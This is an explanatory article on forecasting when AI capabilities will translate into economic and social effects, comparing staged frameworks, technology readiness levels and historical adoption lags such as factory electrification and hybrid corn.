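# Forecasting when AI will change the economy and society, stage by stage

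## Why a date for a capability is not a date for its effects

Some forecasters estimate when an artificial intelligence (AI) system will first be able to do a given kind of work. Others estimate when companies will sell products that do the work, or when employment and output will change as a result. To make a staged forecast, a forecaster picks an effect, lists the steps that must come between a working laboratory system and that effect, estimates how long each step will take, and combines the estimates into a range of dates.

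People routinely confuse the date when an AI capability first appears with the date when it changes the economy. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first, and economists the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one person predicts "AGI by 2030" and another predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Both predictions may be right, since they date different events. RAND, an American research organisation, published the paper, which reviews other people's forecasting work and adds no data of its own. Language models drafted most of its prose under human direction and checking, so it is more useful as a source of definitions than as independent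 evidence.

The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet OpenAI's definition on the day its developers first switch it on, but nobody could know it had met Karnofsky's until the economy had changed. AI researchers, when surveyed, put decades between the two kinds of date.

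### The terms

The legal example here extends an illustration from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. A capability is what an AI system can do when it is first demonstrated, usually inside the organisation that built it. For example, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers. Deployment means putting a capability into products and workflows that people outside the developer use, as when a company builds a legal research tool on a language model and offers it to law firms. Adoption is one firm's or one lawyer's decision to use the tool. Diffusion is the spread of such decisions through a population.

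Transformation is measurable, large-scale change in output, work or institutions. It might qualify if legal advice became much cheaper, or if firms stopped hiring junior staff to read documents. A forecaster has to say in advance how large a change counts, because people with different thresholds can look at the same profession and disagree about whether it has been transformed.

Deployment and adoption are the two stages people most often confuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give an example in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, began offering "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. A forecast of diffusion, meanwhile, means little unless it names the population. According to the *International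 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

A stage is a step that must be largely complete before the outcome can occur, with a start and an end that someone can observe. A lag is the time between the end of one stage and the end of the next. Because each lag runs from one ending to the following one, lags add up without double counting, even where the stages overlap:

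date of the effect = date of the capability + sum of the lags

The speakers in the RAND example could therefore hold a single consistent view, with AGI in 2030 and lags of 15 years in total.

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example, and its productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. The largest dispute in the subject is whether AI's productivity gains will take as long.

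The gap between capability and effect was clear in 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes on half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In December 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, beyond which METR considers its own tasks an unreliable measure. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues judged that AI tools made some workers more productive but that aggregate economic effects were "not yet visible in statistics". Their judgement came a few months before METR's May estimate, and national statistics arrive late, so a modest effect could have begun before anyone measured it.

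### Two published schemes

Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. The first, capability existence, is reached when a system first has the capability, probably within the company that developed it. The second, operational deployment, is reached when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows but has not yet had broad effects. The third, societal transformation, begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

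The date when a capability arrives is itself uncertain. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for scoring models, can show that a system does a narrow task, but the broad abilities that matter most may be hard to verify in a laboratory. A developer may also hold a system back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons, so that outsiders learn of it late. Sarma and colleagues mention that some frameworks add an earlier step and date the inputs, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Inputs are easier to observe, but the same amount of computation can produce systems of quite different ability, and the RAND team treats input thresholds as a rough aid to policy and leaves them out of its main sequence.

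In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor set out a finer sequence, adapted from older literature on how innovations spread. They define invention as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. If a technology is disruptive enough, its diffusion may require changes to the structure of firms and to social norms and laws.

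*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide deck for a talk on the essay, gives an example of each step, a way to measure it and the forces that slow it down. It splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. The table compares his steps with the RAND stages; the matches in the last column are approximate.

| Step in Narayanan's slides | Example | Measure | What slows it | Nearest RAND stage |
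|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (methods and capabilities) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas | Capability existence |
| Innovation (products and applications) | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether professionals work better with the product | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably | Falls between capability existence and operational deployment |
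| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety | Operational deployment |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Onset of societal transformation |

The schemes differ most in their middle stages. RAND's operational deployment requires wide use, so it covers developing a product, deciding to buy it and much of its spread. A forecaster who uses the three stages unchanged has a single lag for all of that, and cannot tell whether the delay comes from unreliable software or cautious customers. Narayanan and Kapoor separate product development from adoption. They need this distinction because much of their case for slow change rests on the claim that a good test score is weak evidence of a useful product. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the bar exam overemphasises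 subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, and underemphasises the practical skills that are hard to test.

The RAND scheme is clearer about the end of the sequence because it makes the measured effect a separate stage. Narayanan and Kapoor end with diffusion and treat economic change as accumulating while diffusion proceeds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that innovation and diffusion form a loop, as with self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software. Safety limited how much larger each round could be than the one before, and the process took more than two decades. The time a product needs to become reliable may therefore depend partly on how many people already use it, so forecasters cannot always estimate the two lags separately.

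### What both schemes leave out

Neither scheme has a stage for financing or manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues treat technology firms' enormous spending on AI infrastructure as a sign of what those firms expect. They list robotics, manufacturing and infrastructure among the reasons transformation might be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the cost of computation and past shortages of suitable chips as limits on the progress of methods.

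Whether a forecaster treats manufacturing as a separate stage or as general friction matters more for some outcomes than for others. A software company can send a legal research tool to every law firm in a country within a day, so a forecaster loses little by ignoring factories. Warehouse robots take longer, because somebody has to raise the capital, build the plant and produce the machines in quantity. An observer could date the start and end of each of these steps. A forecaster who treats them as general friction, which has no end date, will usually fold them into another lag without estimating them.

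Narayanan and Kapoor count changes in norms and laws as part of diffusion, and the RAND team lists labour opposition, public backlash and regulation among the things that could hold deployment back. Neither, though, includes a step where the forecaster must ask whether the public will accept the technology. That question hardly arises for an AI system that drafts letters, but getting permission for one that decides who receives medical treatment could well take longer than all the earlier stages.

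### What the method offers and where it can fail

The first benefit of a staged forecast is that the forecaster has to give reasons for a date, so others can see where they disagree. Suppose one economist expects a capability in 2030 and a lag of 15 years before its effects, and another expects it in 2040 and a lag of five. Both forecast the effects for 2045, but different evidence would change their minds. For example, when interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, they objected in AI as Normal Technology that a weak model did not support their position. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so a breakthrough would not count against them either. They concede in a note that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves.

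Stages also give early warning, because benchmarks, product trials and surveys of use can change before wages and output do. These indicators are useful to people who have decided beforehand what they would conclude from them. Sarma and colleagues suggest points at which planners should revise a slow forecast, such as when AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. They also note that AI systems have already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

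Different institutions need to watch different stages. Security agencies care about the capability itself, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. A ministry planning for unemployment can wait longer for evidence, although the RAND team warns that the ministry must build programmes for displaced workers before they are needed.

A date reached by adding up lags can look more precise than it is, even when half the lags are guesses. Sarma and colleagues say that nobody has a model with validated parameters that links technical capability to societal transformation, and they rate forecasts of economic impact among the least robust signals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that users change their habits slowly but predictably, while institutional reform is much harder to foresee. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century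 technology despite enormous costs. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 and say only that the effects will take decades.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor, his opponents in this debate, describe the essay's technical predictions as "eerily accurate" but say its social predictions generally did not get even the direction right. Kokotajlo has conceded the point. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect if the later stages are harder to forecast than the first.

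A list of stages can also omit a route, because some effects do not have to pass through every stage. A developer could use a new system to speed up its own research for months before any customer sees it, so capabilities could advance quickly with no deployment to observe. Spending on data centres changes the economy before the AI inside them has done any work. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable system would help deploy itself, making the stages shorter than history suggests. The list has to suit the outcome, because a forecaster who starts from a standard list is likely to miss these cases.

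## Choosing the outcome and laying out the stages

Before estimating any lag, a forecaster has to write down the event whose date they want to predict and work out which steps lead to it.

### Writing a checkable outcome

A checkable outcome has a quantity, a threshold, a place and a data source. "AI transforms medicine" is a poor outcome to forecast because it has no threshold and nothing to measure. A forecaster could instead predict the first calendar year in which AI systems issue at least 10% of new prescriptions in the United States without clinician review, according to pharmacy insurance claims.

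This narrower version leaves out some things that matter, including every diagnosis that ends in advice or surgery. The claims would also have to record which prescriptions came from an AI system; otherwise, the forecaster would need another source or another quantity. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and a forecaster who thinks transformation starts at 30% can forecast the date of that threshold instead.

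The wording of a question can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines. Even with a single definition, framing the question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

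The choice of quantity matters as much as the choice of threshold. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes a 1991 argument for hypertext publishing (linking electronic documents, as the web later did). Its author thought the medium could soon be valuable to a small community of knowledge workers, but that matching the number of people who used telephones or television would take "a long time, perhaps never". These two outcomes had different dates, and the forecast for mass use proved far too cautious.

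### How stages connect

After choosing the outcome, the forecaster works backwards from it, asking at each step what must already have happened. The stages rarely form a single sequence, because they can connect in several ways.

Two stages are in sequence when the first has to finish before the second can. For example, engineers had validated automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, under realistic test conditions by the early 2010s. They did not demonstrate it in real operation until 2017, according to Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*.

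Other stages run in parallel, and the outcome arrives only when the last of them finishes. In 2017 Audi presented a system that could drive in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver stayed ready to take over. Audi had built the car, but there was no clear legal framework for selling it, and the company gave up on the system in 2020. Honda received approval for similar technology in Japan later that year.

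When any one of several alternatives is enough, the first to be ready sets the date. A warehouse robot, for example, has to know where it is. The warehouse's owner can install markers, laser reflectors or magnetic lines to guide it, or the manufacturer can build a robot that makes its own map. Slow progress on mapping software would not delay an owner who was willing to refit the building.

Stages overlap when one begins before another has ended. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began carrying passengers without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix in late 2020. Almost six years later, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service had just opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Adoption in Phoenix was therefore under way years before the launch in those three cities. A forecaster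 who lists "launch" as a stage has to say how many cities a service must open in before it counts as launched.

Finally, a later stage can feed back into an earlier one. In 2002, Google launched a service that let people search by speaking. Research on the product continued because people were using it, and their searches gave Google a huge supply of data for improving its speech recognition (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020, *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*).

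### Technology readiness levels

Engineers already have a standard scale for the early part of such a diagram. NASA developed technology readiness levels (TRLs) to judge how mature a technology is, and the European Commission adapted them for its research funding. At level 1 researchers have observed the basic principles, at level 2 they have formulated an application, and at level 3 they have an experimental proof of concept. At level 4 the components work together in a laboratory. At levels 5 and 6 engineers test components and then a prototype in conditions close to real use, and at level 7 they demonstrate a prototype in real operation. At level 8 the system is complete and regulators have certified it, and at level 9 it has worked successfully in service.

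Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels*, applied the scale to AI, following their 2020 technical report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their main addition was a second axis for generality, meaning the range of tasks and conditions a system can handle. They defined several degrees of generality for each technology and rated each one separately, using evidence from research papers and products. A panel of specialists commented on the ratings. In 2020, for example, robot vacuum cleaners were at level 9, robots that fold laundry were at level 3, and a single robot for all the housework was at level 1. A forecaster who asks about "cleaning robots" without saying which kind could therefore defend almost any date for their arrival.

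Some of the ratings were soon out of date. In 2020 the team rated cars that drive themselves within set limits, with no human backup, at readiness levels 5 to 7. The 2022 revision rated them 4 to 7 and found "no commercial level 4 systems worldwide" (level 4 here is the car industry's term for such cars), although it also described Waymo's taxis near Phoenix. By September 2026, according to Compton, Waymo's service covered 14 cities. Within those cities the technology has reached readiness level 9. The 2022 team considered cars that can drive anywhere too ill-defined a category to rate with confidence.

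The 2020 report also put open-ended virtual assistants, which could hold a professional conversation on any topic, at levels 1 to 3. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two years later, and Forethought estimated that about three years after that, a billion people were using chatbots at least weekly. The report's definition also required an assistant to learn its user's routines and anticipate requests, so a rater might hesitate to give today's chatbots a 9, but 1 to 3 is clearly out of date.

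For assistants and self-driving cars, the drop in readiness between one degree of generality and the next was a poor guide to how long the more general version would take. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had suggested that a steep drop could mean a long wait. Assistants had a steep drop but advanced within a few years, while self-driving cars had a gentler one and advanced more slowly. The researchers did note that heavy investment might speed up assistants.

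A high readiness level is also weak evidence of wide use. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report from early 2026, gives Waymo's own count of 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 cities, up from 50,000 in May 2024. That rate comes to about 26 million rides a year, roughly one for every 500 of the 13.5 billion trips Uber completed in 2025. The 2020 report did not cover deployment costs, regulatory delays or social acceptance, and warned that "technological readiness does not mean technological success".

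Readiness ratings partly reflect regulation. Level 8 requires certification, and the 2022 team partly attributed the absence of commercial driverless cars to a lack of laws permitting them. A forecaster who treats a low rating as purely technical and then adds a stage for regulation counts the same legal delay twice.

Researchers have since proposed several replacements. Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, designed a separate scale for machine learning, and a later version includes "switchbacks", which return a project to an earlier level. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) review this work in *RAIL* and explain that the original scale fits AI badly because AI systems depend on data, so one that works in the laboratory can deteriorate unpredictably when conditions change. They cite national security case studies in which commercially mature systems,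 at TRL 9, scored as low as 1 on a scale that also covers governance, staff and data.

Vasquez and colleagues' own scale applies the logic of parallel stages. They rate the setting in which a system has worked, then cap that rating for any known weakness in areas such as data quality or the legal right to use the data:

readiness = the lowest of the setting's level and all the caps

A system piloted in a hospital might score 7 for its setting. But if nobody had established the right to use the patients' records, and that weakness capped readiness at 3, the system's readiness would be 3.

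### Three diagrams compared

The table lays out the stages for three products. The outcomes and their thresholds are illustrative, and the last row is a judgement about which stage would determine how soon the outcome is reached.

| | Coding assistant sold over the internet | General-purpose warehouse robot | AI diagnosis without a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Half of US programmers use an AI agent every working day, according to an annual survey | Robots of this kind pick a quarter of the items US warehouses ship in a year, according to an industry survey | AI systems issue 10% of new US prescriptions without review, according to pharmacy claims |
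| Research and product testing | Continues after launch, with feedback from users | Must first solve the handling of unfamiliar goods | Must produce clinical evidence |
| Financing | Mostly for data centres, which other AI products share | For factories, before manufacture | For clinical trials |
| Manufacture | None of its own | Follows financing | None of its own |
| Public acceptance | Employers' rules on security and checking code | Safety approval, in parallel with manufacture | Legal permission, liability rules and patients' trust, in parallel |
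| Adoption | Starts at launch | Overlaps with manufacture | Starts after legal permission |
| Likely to bind | Adoption | Research, then manufacture | Public acceptance |

The coding assistant has the shortest path. In early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. (METR's much longer time horizons use a lower success threshold.) Developers can add an assistant to software that programmers already use. Forethought makes the same point about spam filters, which reached people through their existing email systems. Since the product exists and needs no factory of its own, the date depends mainly on how quickly programmers and their employers change their habits. If demand outgrew the supply of data centres, the date would depend on financing and construction instead.

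In the 2022 readiness ratings for the robot, research was furthest behind on handling goods. Robots that moved goods around specially adapted buildings were at level 9. Amazon was adding about 15,000 of these a year to carry shelves to human workers, who picked out the items. Robots that could find their own way around ordinary buildings were at levels 7 to 9, and robots that handled the goods themselves were at 5 to 8. These ratings are four years old, so a forecaster should rate handling again before relying on them.

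Once robots can handle goods, the number of robots limits how much work they do. Waymo's driverless cars have a similar limit. Liberal.gr put the fleet at around 3,000 cars, which works out at about 24 paid rides per car per day. Waymo cannot raise the number of rides per car indefinitely, so it will need more cars to keep growing. Warehouse owners also face costs, including a large initial investment and staff who can program and maintain the robots.

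AI diagnosis is software, so apart from its legal and social branch, its diagram would look much like the coding assistant's. Every part of that branch has to be completed. Permission to operate doesn't help a hospital much if it doesn't know who is liable for a missed cancer, and patients may still insist on seeing a doctor. A company could avoid much of the delay by having a doctor approve each diagnosis. That product wouldn't count as the outcome, but its record might supply the evidence regulators want, so a forecaster should draw it as a feedback loop.

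### How many stages to list

A diagram with too few stages hides the bottleneck. Someone who tracked the rollout of Audi's traffic-jam system as a single stage called "deployment" would have seen a delay and might have blamed the software, but the obstacle was legal, and more engineering would not have removed it.

Using too many stages makes double counting more likely. Suppose a forecaster lists clinical validation, safety certification and regulatory approval as separate stages for the diagnostic system, and allows three years for each. If most of each estimate is time spent on the same two-year trial, the forecast counts that trial three times. Stages that depend on the same event are usually better combined into one.

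A stage is a requirement only if the outcome could not occur without it, so the forecaster can check whether developers or customers could skip it. Mass adoption is often unnecessary. Forethought gives the example of automated forecasting, which might influence public debate even if only journalists consulted it, much as satellite data reach everyone through weather forecasts. If the outcome in the warehouse diagram were simply higher output per worker, general-purpose robots would not be a requirement either, because conveyor belts and specialised machines could also raise output.

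Each remaining stage needs an end that outsiders can observe. Obvious markers, such as sales, can mislead. The 2020 readiness report points out that companies sometimes sell products before they are ready, so a first sale is weak evidence of reliability. Customers may also buy a device and soon forget it, so sales are weak evidence of use. The table gives better markers for the warehouse robot. It separates product testing from research because a robot can succeed in a trial and still break down too often to be worth buying.

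| Stage | Observable end marker |
|---|---|
| Research | An independent tester reports that a robot has picked and packed unfamiliar goods in a working warehouse for a month without remote help |
| Product testing | Ten customers renew their contracts after using the robots for a full year |
| Financing | A manufacturer's accounts show committed funds for a plant that can build 50,000 robots a year |
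| Manufacture | The manufacturer delivers 50,000 working robots within 12 months |
| Public acceptance | The robots can legally work beside staff, without barriers, in states that hold three quarters of US warehouse space |
| Adoption | Half of large US warehouses use the robots on most working days |

The thresholds have to be consistent with one another and with the outcome. Before settling on 50,000 robots, the forecaster should estimate how many it would take to pick a quarter of all items. If it would take a million, manufacturing will still be the bottleneck long after the diagram shows it as complete.

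## Estimating delays from past technologies

A forecaster with no direct evidence about how long a stage will take can begin with how long it took for a set of past technologies, called a reference class. The forecaster chooses a start event and an end event, finds both dates for each technology, and uses the median gap as a first estimate and the spread of the gaps as a first range. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate up or down based on evidence about the new technology.

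Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, studied 13 technologies, including cars, video recorders, mobile phones, LED lights and solar panels. The median time from invention to wide commercial use was 32 years. Times ranged from 20 years for LCD televisions to 69 for cars, and the middle seven technologies took between 27 and 44 years.

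The study divides each technology's history into two stages. The first runs from the first laboratory test of a prototype to the first commercial sale, and the second from that sale to the year when use reaches 20% of its peak. Both stages had a median of 18 years, but individual technologies spent between 5 and 37 years in the first and between 8 and 46 in the second. The median for the two stages combined was 32 years, which differs from the 36-year sum of their medians because medians of parts do not generally add up to the median of the whole.

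### Choosing the class

The estimated delay depends on which of the 13 cases resemble the new technology. The median was 27 years for products that replaced something people already used, 35.5 years for products that created a new market, and 43 years for ways of generating electricity. Gross and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from groups of four or five cases, but the differences make sense. A flat-screen television plugs into the same socket as the old one, whereas a power station lasts for decades and its owner has little reason to replace it early.

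Researchers disagree about whether energy transitions have to be slow. Some argue that they can be fast, citing France's nuclear programme and Brazil's switch to biofuels. Critics reply that the fast cases mostly involved a technology that replaced an existing one, was already proven in another market, or had obvious benefits for the buyer, while the slow cases also needed new infrastructure and institutions. A forecaster can use these features to decide which past technologies to compare an AI product with. Although both are software, a coding assistant looks like a replacement for an existing product, while AI diagnosis needs legal changes that put it with the slower cases.

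### Choosing the dates

The "invention" of a technology can mean any of several events decades apart. Gross and colleagues date solar power from 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a working silicon cell, and count 55 years until Germany used it widely in 2009. Counting from the late 1870s, when scientists established the underlying effect in selenium, would make the lag about 130 years.

The end date causes as much trouble. The car's 69 years surprised the researchers, since Americans took to it quickly in the early twentieth century. The delay is so long because the number of vehicles kept growing with population and incomes until at least 2014, and the country did not reach 20% of that peak until 1954. The 24 years for LED lights is too short, because the study stopped counting in 2016, when LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes and, by its own account, had not reached wide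 use. If they eventually take 39 years or more, the median for all 13 technologies rises from 32 to 39.

Thresholds also can't be compared directly when they are percentages of different things. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports that the International Energy Agency predicted technologies such as long-haul electric trucks would take between 18 and more than 100 years to get from a prototype to 1% of the market in the first country to adopt them. The 20% threshold is instead a share of the technology's own peak, so a product that peaks at 5% of its market would reach both thresholds at the same time.

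### Hybrid corn and the parts of a lag

The economist Zvi Griliches showed that an invention can come into use at different times in different places. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to American farmers' use of hybrid seed in each state and crop-reporting district. He summarised each area with three numbers: when use took off, how fast it grew and where it levelled off. The curves fitted very closely. In *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation*, Griliches (1960) explained the differences between areas by how profitable the seed was to use.

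Griliches's explanation of the late adopters is the most useful part of his work for a staged forecast. Farmers in some areas started late partly because nobody had yet bred a hybrid suited to local conditions, and partly because seed producers had not yet entered the market. Griliches separated these two lags, which an observer who counted only farmers' purchases would have mistaken for reluctance to change. An observer could make the same mistake with AI if lawyers in one country seem slow to adopt a legal research tool that no company has adapted to that country's law.

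### Lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) uses a far larger class of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, applies a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It finds a mean lag of 41 years, with averages of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

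These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. Few countries recorded the arrival, so the economists infer it from the shape of the usage curve in later years. This method produced a plausible and precise lag for only 57% of the pairs of country and technology. The length of a lag also depends heavily on how it is defined. Both the energy study and the 139-country study date cars from 1885, but the energy study finds a lag of 69 years for the United States, while the 139-country study finds an average of 39 years across 60 countries, many of them much poorer than the United States.

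A world average is also a poor guide to the countries that adopt first. Someone forecasting AI's effects in the United States needs to know the delay between arrival and wide use, which the 41-year average does not measure. The average is more relevant to forecasts for countries that usually adopt late.

### Factory electrification

The economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electricity, to draw attention to how slowly American factories electrified. David (1989) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Electric motors then provided about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. David (1990) estimated that their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

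Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' accounts from the period to explain the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

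At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. From the 1890s, some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so they could run one workshop without running the rest. Finally, each machine got its own motor, which let managers place machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings.

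Cheaper power was a small part of the benefit. Switching to group motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Most of that gain required a different layout, and a firm with a working set of shafts had little reason to tear them out. Separate motors also needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared motor, because each had to meet its own machine's maximum demand. Many of Devine's early examples of group drive are therefore newly built factories, and some old plants kept their shafts until the 1960s.

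The table shows how many years electrification took to reach three levels of use, counting from two reasonable starting events. The first was in 1882, when Edison began selling electric power. The second was in 1893, when General Electric offered a South Carolina textile mill 17 motors to drive separate groups of machines. The owners accepted, although it was the most expensive bid.

| Start event | Electric motors reach 25% of drive capacity (1909) | About half (around 1920) | 78% (1929) |
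|---|---|---|---|
| Edison sells electric power (1882) | 27 years | 38 years | 47 years |
| General Electric offers group motors (1893) | 16 years | 27 years | 36 years |

Changing the start event moves every estimate by 11 years, and changing the end event moves it by up to 20. For example, if a forecaster counts from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to estimate when AI will do half of some kind of work, the first row gives 2060 and the second gives 2049.

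Which lag to use depends on which event ChatGPT's launch resembles. The launch put a general-purpose product on sale, as Edison did, so the 38-year lag is the better match. The 27-year lag should run from the year when companies first bought AI systems that took over a whole step of their work. If that happened in 2025, for example, the second row gives 2052. AI would then have taken three years to get from the first event to the second, compared with 11 for electricity, which would be a reason to expect shorter lags later on.

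A forecaster interested in productivity needs a different end date. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the acceleration to the new kind of factory built around electric power. But large companies run by salaried managers were maturing at the same time, as Devine acknowledges in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, so dating the gains to 1919 does not establish how much of them electricity caused.

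### Papers, patents and news as markers

Historians may not have settled when recent technologies reached each stage. In 1997 Watts and Porter described a way to estimate these dates by counting documents. A rise in scientific publications marks the research stage, a rise in patents marks development, and a rise in news coverage marks wider application. A forecaster would set a threshold for each count in advance, record the year each count crosses its threshold, and treat the gaps between those years as the lags between stages.

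The threshold matters because the date of a technology's first appearance can be misleading. The earliest paper on solar cells, for example, dates from the 1870s. The counts also mark the start of a stage better than its end. Gross and colleagues stress that research rarely stops when a product goes on sale, so publications may keep rising long after the research stage has ended.

The method also assumes that the counts rise in the expected order, which Jarvenpaa and colleagues tested in 2011. Forecasters can run the same check on their own reference class by plotting the three counts for technologies whose history is complete. If patents often rose before publications, the gap between the two would be useless for estimating the time from research to development. Forecasters have particular reason for care with AI, because a company can keep a method secret instead of patenting it, and newspapers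 may cover an announcement heavily when hardly anyone is using the product.

### Missing failures and faster recent cases

All the studies with a known selection rule over-represent successful technologies. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, partly because good data on them were scarce. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. A median lag of 32 years therefore describes only technologies that eventually succeeded. If half of all comparable technologies never spread, only a quarter of the total would have reached wide use after 32 years. Forecasters can't work out the chance of failure from these lags, so they have to estimate it separately.

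The other main bias works in the opposite direction, because newer technologies have tended to spread faster. In the 139-country data, a technology invented a century later had a lag about a third as long, or about half as long in advanced economies. Extending the trend for advanced economies to a technology invented in 2020 gives a lag of about ten years, although the trend accounts for only a fifth of the variation in lags in those economies.

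Recent lags may look short partly because of how the economists built the sample. The data on 4G mobile networks run from the technology's invention in 2009 to 2023, so they could not have shown a lag of 50 years. The only technologies in the sample invented after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and the study measures these by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Some physical technologies of the late twentieth century were slow, with solar power taking 56 years on average and electric vehicles 37.

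### Do these cases fit AI?

The argument against using electrification to estimate AI's delays is that software needs no new wiring, which helps explain why chatbots spread so quickly. The internet and mobile networks seem more similar to AI than electrification does, and their delays were under a decade.

However, wiring explains less of the old delay than this argument implies. According to Devine, manufacturers generated the electricity for 60 to 70% of their motor capacity themselves between 1899 and 1909. They did not have to wait for a power company to reach them, although they did have to pay for a generating plant. Learning to organise production around the motor and building factories to suit it took longest. A bank or hospital that adds AI to its existing procedures may be repeating the first step of electrification, when factories used a large motor to turn their old shafts.

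Still, much of the reorganisation in factories was physical. Managers had to move heavy machines and often needed a new building. An insurance company can change who checks a claim without altering its offices, but it still has to retrain staff, reassign responsibility and find out which new arrangement works. None of the lag studies measures how long that takes when no construction is involved. Some forecasters also expect capable AI to do part of the reorganising.

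The two sides are partly describing different stages, so a forecaster can use different reference classes for different stages. The internet is a reasonable starting point for estimating how soon people can get an AI product. Electrification is a better first estimate of how long a large employer needs to rebuild its work around that product, though the estimate should be somewhat shorter because nobody has to replace buildings. The lag could be much shorter than it was for electrification if new firms, which have no old layout to give up, quickly win business from established ones.

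## From a demonstration to a product that is reliable and worth buying

The time from first prototype test to first sale varied so widely among past technologies that the median time is only a rough guide. Evidence about a specific AI product can narrow the range.

A demonstration shows that a system can succeed under conditions its developers chose, but customers will use it under different ones. The hospital software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests. But in hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

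Even a tool that rarely fails needs more work before anyone can rely on it. Somebody has to connect it to the customer's records and software, and decide who checks its output and who pays for its mistakes. The customer then compares the cost of all this with the cost of the current method.

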